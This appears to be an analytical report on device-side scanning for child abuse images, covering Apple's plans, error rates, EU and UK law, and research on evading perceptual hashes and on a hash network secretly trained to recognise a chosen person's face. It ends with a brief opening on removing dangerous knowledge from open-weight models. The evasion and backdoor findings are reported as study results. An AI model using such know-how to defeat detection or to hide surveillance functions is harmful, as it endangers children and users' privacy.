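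Finding new images requires a classifier, a machine-learning model trained on illegal and innocent pictures to estimate how much a new picture resembles the illegal ones. There is no original to compare the picture with, so somebody has to judge what it shows. A parent's photo of a toddler in the bath and a picture taken by an abuser may have a lot in common, and the age of a teenager or young adult can be impossible to tell from a photo.

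Abelson and colleagues point out that when a classifier is on the phone, an attacker who has the model can test it as often as they like and might extract some of its training material. A phone also can't run as large a model as a server can.

Grooming is even harder to detect, because the evidence is spread over a conversation. "Are your parents home?" is an ordinary question from an aunt, but it is alarming from an adult stranger who has spent weeks winning a child's trust. The software would need to work out who the two people are, how old they are and what one of them intends. Keyword lists do badly at this kind of task. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of some 5,000 words in several languages that Europol, the EU's police agency, used to search for drugs and guns. They argue that if it were used on everyone's phone, it would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. Spam filters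 do better partly because they compare messages across millions of accounts, which software with access to only one phone's messages can't do.

Phones can run much better language models now than they could in 2021, so the computing limits that Abelson and colleagues describe have eased. A better model should make fewer obvious mistakes about hunters, but it still can't tell from the text alone whether "Emma, 14" is really fourteen.

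### Warning the user or reporting to someone else

How much a mistake matters depends on what the software does next. In 2021, alongside its iCloud scanning system, Apple announced Communication Safety, which uses a classifier to look for sexually explicit pictures in the Messages app on children's accounts. When the software finds one, it blurs the picture and warns the child before they view or send it. It does not compare pictures with a database of illegal images or report anything to Apple or the police.

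If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless picture, the child sees an unnecessary warning and can tap through it. Apple's review cites this as a reason false matches do less damage here. The feature can therefore tolerate a higher error rate than a system that reports people to the authorities could. It can also flag new images, which the iCloud design could not.

Under the design Apple announced in August 2021, the phone would notify parents who had signed up for it if a child under 13 went ahead after two warnings. Abelson and colleagues point out that most threats to children come from people they know, including family members, so a notice to a parent would sometimes reach the wrong person. Apple dropped the notice before it released the feature in December 2021. The current version, described on Apple's present-day *Expanded Protections for Children* page, notifies no one. It is on by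 default for children and covers videos as well as photos, and other companies can build it into their own apps. Since iOS 18, viewing or sending a sensitive picture on the child's device requires the family's Screen Time passcode, so a parent may still find out if the child doesn't know the passcode and has to ask.

A warning can help a child who is being pressured for pictures, a case that user reports often miss. It would not stop two adults who both want to exchange abuse images, because they would ignore it. Apple also does not apply the feature to adult accounts.

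Warnings would also make it harder to keep the list of known images secret. Bhowmick and colleagues required that all information about matches be hidden from the phone, because a user who could see matches could add test pictures and work out what was on the list. A messaging app that warned about listed images, or refused to send them, would reveal matches to users, who could then keep editing a picture until the app let it through.

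### Apple's withdrawal

Apple never released the iCloud system. After strong criticism from privacy advocates, it said in September 2021 that it would pause to collect input and make improvements, according to IAPP's *Apple to expand encryption in its cloud backups, halts CSAM rollout*. In December 2022 it cancelled the plan and, at about the same time, announced wider encryption for iCloud backups.

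Gizmodo's *Apple Officially Cancels Its Plans to Scan iCloud Photo* quotes Apple's statement to *Wired* that "children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". Apple said it would instead invest in Communication Safety, which parents still had to turn on at that point, as KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* reported. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) noted that Apple had not explained why it was dropping the design.

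Apple explained more fully why it had abandoned the plan in August 2023, after a child-safety group called the Heat Initiative pressed it to respond, according to a later update to *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning* (Tsai, 2022). Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that the company had consulted widely and concluded that it could not build the system in practice without endangering its users' security and privacy. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to search encrypted messages for other things.

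Apple's critics had made much the same argument two years earlier. Apple replied that it would refuse any request to add other kinds of images to the list.

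## Errors, evasion and wider use of device scanning

People continued to argue over whether device scanning could work on other services after Apple withdrew its own plan. Critics expect such software to flag too many innocent people, doubt it would catch offenders who take precautions, and fear that governments would use it to search for other things. How strong these objections are depends on the design, especially on whether the software looks for known images or tries to recognize new ones.

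### False alarms when illegal images are rare

Suppose people send a billion pictures a day on a messaging service, and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are illegal. A classifier checks every picture, detecting 90% of the illegal ones and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the innocent ones. Each day it would flag 900 illegal pictures and about a million innocent ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged pictures would be illegal.

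Now suppose that all 1,000 illegal pictures are copies of known images, and that the software compares hashes instead of judging what a picture shows. If it detects 90% of them and wrongly flags only one innocent picture in a billion, it still finds 900 and flags about one innocent picture a day.

| | Classifier for new images | Matching of known images |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal pictures found | 900 | 900 |
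| Innocent pictures flagged | About 1,000,000 | About 1 |
| Share of flagged pictures that are illegal | 0.09% | 99.9% |

Most alarms will be right only if the false-alarm rate is lower than the share of pictures that are illegal. Hash matching can plausibly have a rate that low. The classifier in this example judges 99.9% of innocent pictures correctly, but its false-alarm rate is still a thousand times too high.

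Human reviewers could stop most of these mistakes from reaching the police. At ten seconds a picture, reviewing a million pictures a day would take about 2,800 hours, or the work of some 350 people, which a large company could afford. But they would see a million innocent private pictures every day. Many would presumably show children or naked adults, since the classifier is most likely to flag these by mistake.

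A second classifier might reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, both would flag only about 1,000 innocent pictures, along with 810 illegal ones. The mistakes would probably be related, though, because a bath-time photo that fools one classifier is likely to fool another. The provider could also make the classifier require stronger evidence before flagging a picture, and accept that it would miss more abuse.

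The assumed share of illegal pictures is about right. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) covers companies that voluntarily scanned messages on their own servers under a temporary EU rule. Microsoft identified 2.7 items per million as abuse material in both 2023 and 2024. The true share must be somewhat higher, since Microsoft cannot count what it missed. But even ten illegal pictures per million would still mean about a hundred false alarms for each correct one.

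The 0.1% false-alarm rate is also realistic, but the Commission presents it misleadingly. It cites Thorn, the child-safety organization, as saying that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are illegal. Both figures can be true only if roughly one picture in ten is illegal, which might describe a test set but not people's messages. If one picture in a million were illegal, the same classifier's precision would be about 0.09%.

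For known images, the Commission gives a false-alarm rate of at most one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool. It does not say whether the rate is per picture or per comparison with a single listed code, and the difference is large when the list holds millions of codes. Apple's test of NeuralHash found three false matches in 100 million photos. At that rate, the example above would produce about thirty false matches a day.

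### What companies and police report

Companies have published some error figures, but each counts errors in its own way.

| Company | What it counted as an error | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm, as a share of all matches | 1.14% | 0.54% |
| Meta | Items restored and account actions reversed, as a share of items acted on | 0.32% | 0.12% |
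| Yubo, a social app | Cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |

Google's figure is the easiest to interpret. In 2024 its reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 matches, so nearly all the matches were correct. Meta counts a mistake only if it reversed its decision. Users appealed decisions on about 76,900 items in 2024 and Meta restored about 1,800, but this count leaves out anyone who was wrongly flagged and didn't appeal.

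Yubo's software was wrong far more often than Google's, as one would expect of software that judges conversations, but moderators acted on most of what it flagged, so it did much better than the classifier in the example. Grooming is probably much more common on a social app for young people than illegal pictures are among all messages. The base-rate problem is therefore worst when software checks everyone, and a classifier that would be useless across all of WhatsApp might do well where abuse is concentrated.

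Police figures instead measure how many reports concern something criminal under national law. Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and 106,353 of them, about half, concerned something criminal under German law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a joint release by the interior ministry, federal police and child-abuse commissioner. A Bundestag paper gives 89,336 for 2023, also about half of that year's reports. The head of the federal police said that his force ultimately passed about 16,000 cases to the German states in 2024, as heise online's *Sexual abuse* reported.

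The other half of the German reports are not necessarily scanning errors, because a company can correctly identify a picture that breaks its own rules or American law but not German law. Sweden also told the Commission that several reports can concern one suspect, so there will be fewer cases than reports.

British figures show a similar drop. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, write that the National Crime Agency received 102,842 NCMEC reports in 2021 and referred 20,038 to local police. That year, police arrested or voluntarily interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson could not tell how many of these outcomes resulted from the reports.

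In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, an opponent of the EU rule, attacks the Commission's findings mainly for this gap in the evidence. The Commission concedes that its data cannot settle whether the scanning was proportionate, but sees no sign that it was disproportionate and points to thousands of identified children. Most of those children come from countries that did not separate online cases from others. Germany reported 19,344 for 2024, including some whose abuse may have had nothing to do with the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports and found six in a year when it received 18,276 reports. Identifying children isn't the only benefit of scanning, but Breyer is right that nobody has measured the benefit properly.

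### Evasion and deliberate false alarms

Someone who trades abuse images has a reason to alter them so that they no longer match the list. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested how well five common perceptual hashes, including Meta's PDQ, withstand such changes. They used ordinary pictures and assumed an attacker who could see the hash of any picture but did not know how the hash function worked. More than 99.9% of the pictures escaped detection after small changes that preserved their content.

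A provider might add altered copies to the list, but Jain and colleagues found the possible changes too varied for this to help much. It might also accept looser matches, but the researchers estimate that thresholds loose enough to make the attack harder would probably flag more than a billion pictures a day. That would bring back the problem of false alarms on a larger scale than with any classifier.

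Newer hashes use neural networks, but they remain vulnerable to attack. Struppek and colleagues attacked NeuralHash in 2021, and Prokos and colleagues published further attacks on perceptual hashes in 2023. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer hashes. An attacker with full knowledge of the system succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, and every time against NeuralHash. Without access to the hash's internals, the attacker succeeded 20.6% of the time on average and 35.2% against NeuralHash.

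The higher figures are probably the better guide for device scanning, because the hash function has to be on the phone, where people can study it. Abelson and colleagues note that outsiders took barely two weeks to reverse-engineer a version of NeuralHash that was already in iOS 14.

Sun and colleagues also built a two-part defence. When the software compares two pictures, it adds slight random noise to both, repeats the comparison many times and uses the majority result. The defender also alters each picture imperceptibly before publication, so that later changes are less likely to prevent a match. Together, these measures cut the success rate of fully informed attacks from 98.6% to 11.8%.

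Strengthening the original works for a photographer protecting new pictures, but abuse images reach the list only after offenders have made and shared them, so nobody can strengthen them before an attacker has a copy. The remaining defense is the repeated comparisons, which on their own reduced the success rate only to 43.8%. They also rely on random noise that the attacker cannot control, which is a safer assumption on a company's server than on the attacker's phone.

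Even where the full defence is usable, it can make a hash miss more edited pictures. One hash missed 0.5% of pictures after ordinary edits without the defence and 23.6% with it, mainly after cropping and rotation. Another hash, designed to have a mathematical guarantee against evasion, resisted attacks very well with the defence, but it matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test whether or not the defence was used.

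Scanning could still catch some offenders. Companies have matched images on their servers for more than 15 years, and offenders could easily have learned of this, yet Meta still identified 1.5 million items of abuse material from EU users in 2024. Many people evidently take no precautions. But one skilled person could write a simple evasion tool for everyone else, and the scanner would then mostly catch people who hadn't heard of the tool.

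The same weakness allows deliberate false alarms. Within 48 hours of NeuralHash's code being published, anonymous users had made harmless pictures with chosen hashes and released a toolkit for making more, according to Abelson and colleagues. Someone could send such pictures to a journalist to try to get the journalist investigated, or spread them widely to overwhelm the reviewers.

Levy and Robinson reply that several independent checks come before any referral to the police. This is a good answer to the risk of framing someone, particularly as a malicious person can already send a journalist real abuse images and then report them. It is a weaker answer to flooding, because the reviewers would have too much to check.

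### From abuse images to other targets

Better hashes would not answer the objection that matters most to Abelson and colleagues, because a more accurate scanner would also be more useful for other kinds of surveillance. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A scanner can search for anything on its list. A new list could make it look for pictures of a protest, and a software update could extend it to text or to files that the user never sends.
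2. Once the scanner exists, governments will want to use it for more than child abuse.
3. The company cannot count on being able to refuse, because it has to obey the law wherever it has staff and customers.
4. Users and outside experts would have trouble noticing a change, because nobody may publish the illegal images on the list.
5. The only remaining protection would therefore be the law, which governments can change and have sometimes overstepped.

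They conclude that nobody should install such software on everyone's devices, but they do not rule out searching particular suspects' devices with a court's permission.

A company that can update a phone's software could already add a scanner for anything it liked. Apple's system would therefore have made surveillance easier and harder to refuse, rather than possible for the first time. Once a company runs a scanner, it only has to change a list to search for other material, so it can no longer tell a government that it would have to build one.

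There is good evidence of pressure to extend scanning to new targets. By the end of 2020 the EU was discussing terrorism and organized crime alongside child abuse as reasons for gaining access to encrypted material. In 2009 China ordered the installation of a program called Green Dam on all new PCs. It described the program as a pornography filter, but Green Dam also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. The program was so badly written that any website a user visited could take control of the computer.

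Apple's record gives some reason to doubt its promise to refuse such demands. It moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and it removed a voting app backed by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. Apple's two-jurisdiction rule for the list would not stop allied governments from cooperating. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together.

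Still, wider use may not be inevitable. Operating-system companies have sometimes fought government demands for access, as Apple did in 2016. Server scanning has relied on secret lists for years, and information that companies gave the European Commission indicates that they designed their tools only to find abuse material. This is somewhat reassuring, but the information comes from the companies themselves, and server scanning covers only what people upload, while a scanner on a phone could reach everything stored there. Repression by even a few governments would also be a serious harm, even if most governments never asked for wider scanning.

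### A hash that also recognizes faces

Even a careful audit of the list can miss a secret target. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the target was hidden in the hash function instead.

The researchers started from a neural network that had won a competition for detecting copied images. They trained ten ordinary versions to match copies, and ten "dual-purpose" versions that also gave similar hashes to different photos of one chosen person. Each dual-purpose version had its own target and learned that person's face from about 100 photos. They then tested all the versions on new photos.

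| Median result | Ordinary version | Dual-purpose version |
|---|---|---|
| Copied images detected | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photos of the chosen person detected | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people matched to the right person | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The hidden function did not reduce the network's performance on its official task. The network also did not become a general face recognizer, which an auditor might have noticed by testing it on random people.

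The list also needs an entry for the target, and adding a photo of the person would reveal who was being targeted. Jain and colleagues showed that a single illegal-looking picture, subtly altered to have the right hash, is enough. They used pictures of dogs in place of illegal images, and the altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. An auditor who inspected every image on such a list would find only images that belonged there.

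In the experiment, performance fell sharply with fewer than 50 training photos, and a version trained to find all ten people at once recognized only 51.3% of their new photos. Matches for a target were also often wrong, with a median precision of 48%. In a simulated scanning system, both kinds of network flagged close to 3,000 innocent pictures per million, about three times the false-alarm rate of the classifier in the earlier example. No provider could use such settings on a billion pictures a day, but stricter settings gave similar results for the chosen faces.

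More importantly, the attacker must both supply the hash function and receive the flagged pictures. Under Apple's design, a government would have needed Apple to adopt its network. Even then, the flagged pictures would have gone to an Apple employee, as low-resolution copies and only after thirty matches. The attack fits better with a law under which a public agency provides the software and reports go straight to the authorities.

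Jain and colleagues found nothing conspicuous in the network's internal activity. An auditor who tested photos of the targeted person would see the matches at once, but would need to know whom to test. A simpler hash such as PDQ, which uses a fixed formula instead of a trained network, would probably leave less room to hide face recognition, so a provider worried about this might reasonably prefer one.

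### The case for scanning

Levy and Robinson reply to the critics. Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at its parent intelligence agency, GCHQ, though they did not write on behalf of the government. They argue that the debate focuses too much on offenders who swap known images. Online child abuse also includes grooming, images that people share out of disgust, and live abuse that distant viewers pay to direct.

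The objections are stronger in some of these cases than in others. An offender sending images to another offender may well use a modified app that disables the scanner, but a child being groomed by a stranger almost certainly will not. Levy and Robinson therefore suggest putting a language model on the child's phone that looks for signs of grooming, warns the child and encourages them to report the conversation. Like Apple's Communication Safety, this would send nothing to anyone unless the user chose to. They admit that researchers still need to study how a mistaken warning might affect the child's relationship with the other person.

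They argue that metadata would not be enough, because a tip that somebody is "probably involved in something dodgy", with no supporting picture or message, would almost certainly not justify surveillance or an arrest.

Hash matching can help people whose abuse was photographed years ago, because copies of those images still circulate and every new viewer adds to the harm. The usual complaint that it finds only old images overlooks this. A classifier for new images or a warning on a child's phone would do nothing about the copies unless it also recognized them.

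Without some form of scanning, much of this material goes undetected. According to the European Commission, NCMEC reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the worldwide fall in its reports in 2024 partly to services adopting end-to-end encryption and no longer looking for the material. Newswav's *‘Infinite violations’* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds abuse images and gets them removed, has only "a partial view" of the problem because its analysts cannot see into encrypted spaces or behind paywalls.

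The EU's temporary permission for voluntary scanning lapsed in 2026, which might have shown how much the scanning contributed. In June, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reported that German police were still receiving more than 10,000 reports of suspected child abuse a month and that the lapse had changed nothing. That conclusion goes too far, since the monthly average in 2024 was about 17,000. But the continuing reports do suggest that many never depended on the permission. Even in 2024, only 36% of the reports concerning the EU came from messaging and email services.

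Together, these arguments make a strong case for looking for known images and for helping children on their own phones. The case for a classifier that reports adults to the authorities is much weaker, because the base-rate problem remains.

### Letting the public check the list

Levy and Robinson accept that users of a scanner like Apple's could not tell which images it was looking for, but they think this is relatively simple to fix. Child-protection organizations around the world would keep one consistent list, and cryptography would assure users that a phone's database contained only entries from that list. The organizations would publicly vouch for the list, and auditors would inspect it privately.

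In 2023 Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer designed protocols that would let the public check more of this without seeing the list. A provider could prove that particular outside groups had approved the whole list. It could also prove that a given lawful picture, such as a famous photograph of the Tiananmen protests, was not on it. The system would eventually notify anyone whose picture it had wrongly flagged.

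These checks would make Apple's promise much easier to test. A company that secretly added its own images could not produce a valid proof of outside approval, and journalists could ask about any picture they thought a government might want to find. A notice comes too late to stop a stranger from looking at the picture, but repeated notices would show that something was wrong.

However, a proof of approval shows only that a group approved an entry, not that the image is illegal or that the group was honest and free to refuse. It might not expose the hidden face recognizer either, since an honest organization could look at the altered image and approve it. A proof that a certain photo is not on the list might reveal the trick, but only if somebody thought to ask about a photo of the right person.

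The proofs also don't show whether the phone is running the software they describe, or what future versions will look for. They can't stop a government from expanding what is scanned for, either. If a law required the approving groups to add pictures of a banned demonstration, the provider could publish a valid proof that the groups had added them.

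## Laws on scanning encrypted messages

If the law is the main protection against wider scanning, as Abelson and colleagues concluded, much depends on what lawmakers allow or require. The EU and the UK have both considered making companies search private messages for child abuse material. The EU's first plan, in 2022, covered encrypted messages. The EU has since moved away from that plan, although a proposal leaked in December 2026 could partly reverse this. In 2023 the UK gave its regulator, Ofcom, a power that could extend to encrypted messages.

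### The EU's retreat from compulsory scanning

The European Commission drafts EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have to agree on the text. In May 2022 the Commission proposed permanent rules on child sexual abuse, widely known as "Chat Control". The rules would have let authorities issue detection orders, which require a service to search for illegal material. The draft included end-to-end encrypted content, which companies would have checked by client-side scanning, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, an article for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org.

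In 2023, Parliament rejected scanning encrypted content. It was willing to keep detection orders, but only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judicial authority's approval.

The Council took until 26 November 2025 to agree on its position, and dropped compulsory detection. The Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* (2025), written by campaigners for encryption, lists the main changes. Companies' existing permission to scan unencrypted private messages voluntarily would become permanent. They would also have to assess the risk that people use their service for child abuse, and take "all reasonable mitigation measures" if they found such a risk. After three years, the Commission would reconsider whether to make detection compulsory.

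The Coalition called this a win for encryption but objected that companies could still scan everyone else's messages. It argued that privacy shouldn't depend on whether users know which of their chats are encrypted.

### A permission that lapsed and came back

Companies need permission to scan because EU privacy rules for electronic communications have covered messaging and webmail since 21 December 2020, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). A 2021 regulation exempted companies that scanned for child abuse material, and lawmakers later extended the exemption to 3 April 2026 while they worked on the permanent rules.

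In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the temporary exemption from the ePrivacy Directive by another two years. Parliament voted for an amended version on 11 March 2026, by 458 votes to 103, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). But Parliament and the Council could not agree. Parliament rejected the extension on 26 March, and the exemption lapsed. Some large companies continued scanning anyway, Meister reported in June in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026).

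The Council then sent the proposal back to Parliament for a second reading, where different voting rules apply. The text passes unless an absolute majority of all members, 360 votes, rejects or amends it, so an absent member in effect supports it. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups that opposed the measure, gives the results of the vote on 9 July:

| Proposed change | For | Against | Outcome |
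|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the permission entirely | 314 | 276 | Failed |
| Allow scanning of specific suspects only | 322 | 255 | Failed |
| Forbid scanning for new abuse images | 345 | 237 | Failed |
| Forbid scanning for grooming | 346 | 254 | Failed |

The votes show that most members who took part wanted tighter limits on scanning, but EDRi is too confident in concluding that negotiators now know "for sure" that Parliament has no majority for mass scanning. The 112 members who did not vote on rejecting the permission could easily have changed the result under ordinary rules.

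Two amendments protecting encrypted messages did reach 360 votes, and the Commission and Council accepted them. The new regulation applies until 3 April 2028. Article 1(3) excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". For client-side scanning, "will be" appears to cover a picture that a phone checks before encrypting it, and "has been" appears to cover one that it checks after decryption.

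Under the exclusion, a company that scans encrypted messages cannot rely on this exemption and has to comply with the ordinary confidentiality rules. The exclusion does not separately ban device scanning.

For unencrypted messages, the regulation requires a person to confirm a suspected new abuse image or case of grooming before the company reports it. Matches with known images do not need this confirmation. Software that checks text may look for patterns that suggest abuse, but must not be able to work out what the conversation is about. Companies must publish their error rates and keep them as low as possible, but the regulation does not set a maximum rate.

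### Scanning everyone or scanning suspects

By June 2026, negotiators working on permanent rules had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content. Meister thought this should rule out client-side scanning if the agreement held. The negotiators then turned to whose unencrypted messages companies should search.

The Council wants to let companies scan all their users' messages. Parliament wants to let authorities require a company to scan, but only for known material, in the accounts of particular suspects, and with a judge's approval. The Council's scheme would therefore affect far more people, even though it is voluntary for companies.

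National governments reasonably doubt that targeted orders would add much, because police who have a suspect can already demand data from the company and examine it themselves. Many investigations begin when a company finds an image and reports an account unknown to the police, and an order that requires a suspect first cannot start such an investigation.

Parliament's best argument is legal. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would be unlawful and fail in court. She firmly opposes the plan, but Meister reports that the Council's own lawyers consider general searches of private communications unlawful and objected to the compromise then under discussion for that reason. They saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

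Governments also disagree about what companies should look for. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, describes a German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine countries wanted scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Several others wanted to leave out grooming, and some wanted known images only. France and Hungary insisted on including grooming, which is the hardest of the three for software to judge. The Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty was keeping some providers from scanning on a large scale across the EU.

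A sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). By late November Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings, was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of its political groups. Ireland denied having contacted the leaders.

### The December leak and the scientists' letter

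On 1 December 2026 the French news outlet Contexte published a leaked document with a new Irish proposal. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the proposal would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this change could allow client-side scanning.

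The warning seems sound, because without the exclusion, a company that wanted to check pictures on its users' phones could argue that the permission covered it. But the leaked change would not by itself require any company to do this, and the proposal may be dropped during the talks. France had already described leaving encrypted content alone as a concession by governments to Parliament, so the Council may be treating it as something to bargain with.

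The leak also showed that negotiators were discussing a combination of voluntary scanning and broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this a ridiculous compromise because Parliament had asked for targeted measures instead of mass scanning.

On the same day, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that 594 scientists and security researchers had signed an open letter against the plans. A day later, *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros* (Alvy, 2026) put the number above 650. The signatories argue that detection tools would expose innocent people's messages to companies and authorities, and that attackers could evade the tools and trigger false matches. They compare scanning to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes.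 They support Parliament's plan to search only suspects identified by a judicial authority.

The researchers warn in their letter that an error rate of a few per cent would expose millions of people. This is a fair warning about classifiers, but not about matching known images. They also object to searching people who are not suspected of anything, and that objection does not depend on error rates.

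National ambassadors met on 2 December to consider the Council's negotiating position, and the next round of talks with Parliament is scheduled for 8 December. If the negotiators fail to agree, the temporary regulation, which excludes encrypted messages, stays in force until April 2028.

### The UK's technology notices

In the UK, section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom give a company a "technology notice" if Ofcom considers it necessary and proportionate. Two kinds of notice could affect private messages.

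The first kind of notice requires a company to use accredited technology to find child sexual exploitation and abuse content and take it down, or to stop people from encountering it. This applies to private as well as public content, whereas notices about terrorism can cover only public content. The second kind requires the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find suitable technology for child abuse content, so a company may still have to act when no ready-made tool exists.

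The notice provisions, sections 121 to 129, mention neither encryption nor scanning on phones. But under section 125(5), a notice requiring a service to use a technology also requires any design changes the technology needs to work effectively. An encrypted service given such a notice would probably have to check images on users' devices or give up end-to-end encryption for the messages concerned.

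Before Ofcom can issue a notice requiring a company to use a technology, it must obtain a report from an independent expert, send the company a warning notice, and give it time to respond. Ofcom must also consider how common the illegal content is on the service, the effects on free expression, privacy and journalists' sources, and whether something less intrusive would work. The company can appeal. A notice to use a technology can last up to three years.

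For a notice to develop technology, section 124(4) drops free expression, privacy law, journalism and less intrusive alternatives from the list of matters that Ofcom must particularly consider. This has some logic, since nobody can judge the effects of a tool that doesn't exist yet, but a company might spend years building a scanner before Ofcom had to weigh those effects. Ofcom could then apparently issue a notice to use it without a new expert report or warning, though it would have to consider the full list at that point.

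**The accuracy standard.** Ofcom, or someone it appoints, can accredit a technology only if it meets minimum standards of accuracy that the government has approved and published. The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) use an audit of the developer's evidence rather than a maximum false-positive rate. Assessors give each answer five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with notable limitations, or zero. A tool needs at least 80 out of 100 for its performance measurements, which must include the false-positive rate. It also needs at least 40 on every other objective, at least 60 on each of four broader principles, and at least 60 overall.

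The scores measure how good the evidence is, so a score of 80 does not mean a tool is right 80% of the time. If the section on performance had five questions, a tool could pass it with four top marks and a zero. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom decided against mandatory independent testing.

A flexible standard is useful because the error rate a service can tolerate depends on how common abuse material is on that service. But it leaves Ofcom to make the most important judgement when deciding on a particular notice. Ofcom acknowledges in its draft that accrediting a tool does not mean requiring it would be proportionate.

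**Feasibility.** Index on Censorship's campaign document *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) states that the government has admitted that no accredited technology exists yet. The group thinks such technology would probably be client-side scanning. When it wrote this in November 2025, no technology could have been accredited, because the government had not yet published the standards. The admission is therefore weak evidence about whether ministers think encrypted messages can be scanned safely.

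The Act does not require Ofcom to consider whether a company can technically do what a notice demands. Ofcom promises to consider this anyway in the legal annex to its May 2026 statement. That should make an impossible demand unlikely, but the promise is in guidance, which Ofcom can revise. The promise also doesn't settle the hardest case, in which a company could build a scanner but believes that doing so would endanger its users.

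In its annual report on the power, Ofcom (2026) described its work during 2025 as preparatory. It published its guidance on notices in May 2026, and the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Someone still has to accredit a tool before Ofcom can require a company to use it. A notice to develop a tool does not require accreditation.

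### Which laws can push a company towards device scanning

A law can lead to device scanning without mentioning it. How likely this is depends on what the law requires and whether it excludes encrypted messages.

| Kind of law | Example | What it means for an encrypted service |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | UK notice to use accredited technology | The company must find the material, probably by scanning devices or weakening its encryption |
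| Permission | The EU's temporary regulation | The company may not rely on it to scan encrypted messages |
| Duty to reduce risk | The Council's 2025 position | The company must take reasonable measures, but has some choice about which |
| Targeted order | Parliament's position | No scanning, because Parliament excludes encrypted messages |

The UK mandate is the clearest case of indirect pressure. It specifies a result, as India's rule on tracing messages does, and requires the company to change its service to achieve it. Otherwise, the company can appeal, stop offering encryption or leave the country.

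A duty to reduce risk is vaguer but can have a similar effect. Under the Council's position, any feature that lets people share pictures counts as increasing risk, especially in a messaging app, so almost every messaging company would have some risk to reduce. A company could offer better reporting tools or let users control who may contact them. If a regulator decided that these measures were not enough, the company would have to add others, and scanning would be an obvious option.

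The UK limits this kind of pressure. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend ways for companies to meet their general safety duties, but under the Act they cannot recommend software that analyses private messages or their metadata. To make a company scan private messages, Ofcom has to use a technology notice, which involves additional steps. Companies may still feel some pressure from the general duties. TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026* reports that two file-sharing services with end-to-end encryption were leaving the UK. Its suggestion that they may have feared for their systems' integrity is a guess, and the case concerns stored files rather than messages.

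Targeted orders apply only to suspects, so far fewer people would have their messages searched than under general scanning. If lawmakers extended these orders to encrypted messages, the company would need a way to scan a suspect's phone. It could put a dormant scanner in everyone's app and turn it on when a judge approved, or send the suspect a special version of the app. The first method would put scanning software on every phone, which is much of what Abelson and colleagues object to. The second would give people a reason to distrust updates.

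A permission to scan messages does not by itself put pressure on companies, because they can decline to use it. The leaked Irish proposal matters more if the final EU law also requires companies to reduce risk. At present, a company can answer a regulator's request for more action by pointing out that the permission does not cover encrypted messages. If negotiators removed that exclusion, the company would instead have to argue that scanning its users' phones was not a "reasonable" measure.

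## Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model

Developers usually build restrictions into an open-weight model through refusal training, but a model trained to refuse may still contain the dangerous knowledge. A model can't provide knowledge that it never learned or has actually lost.

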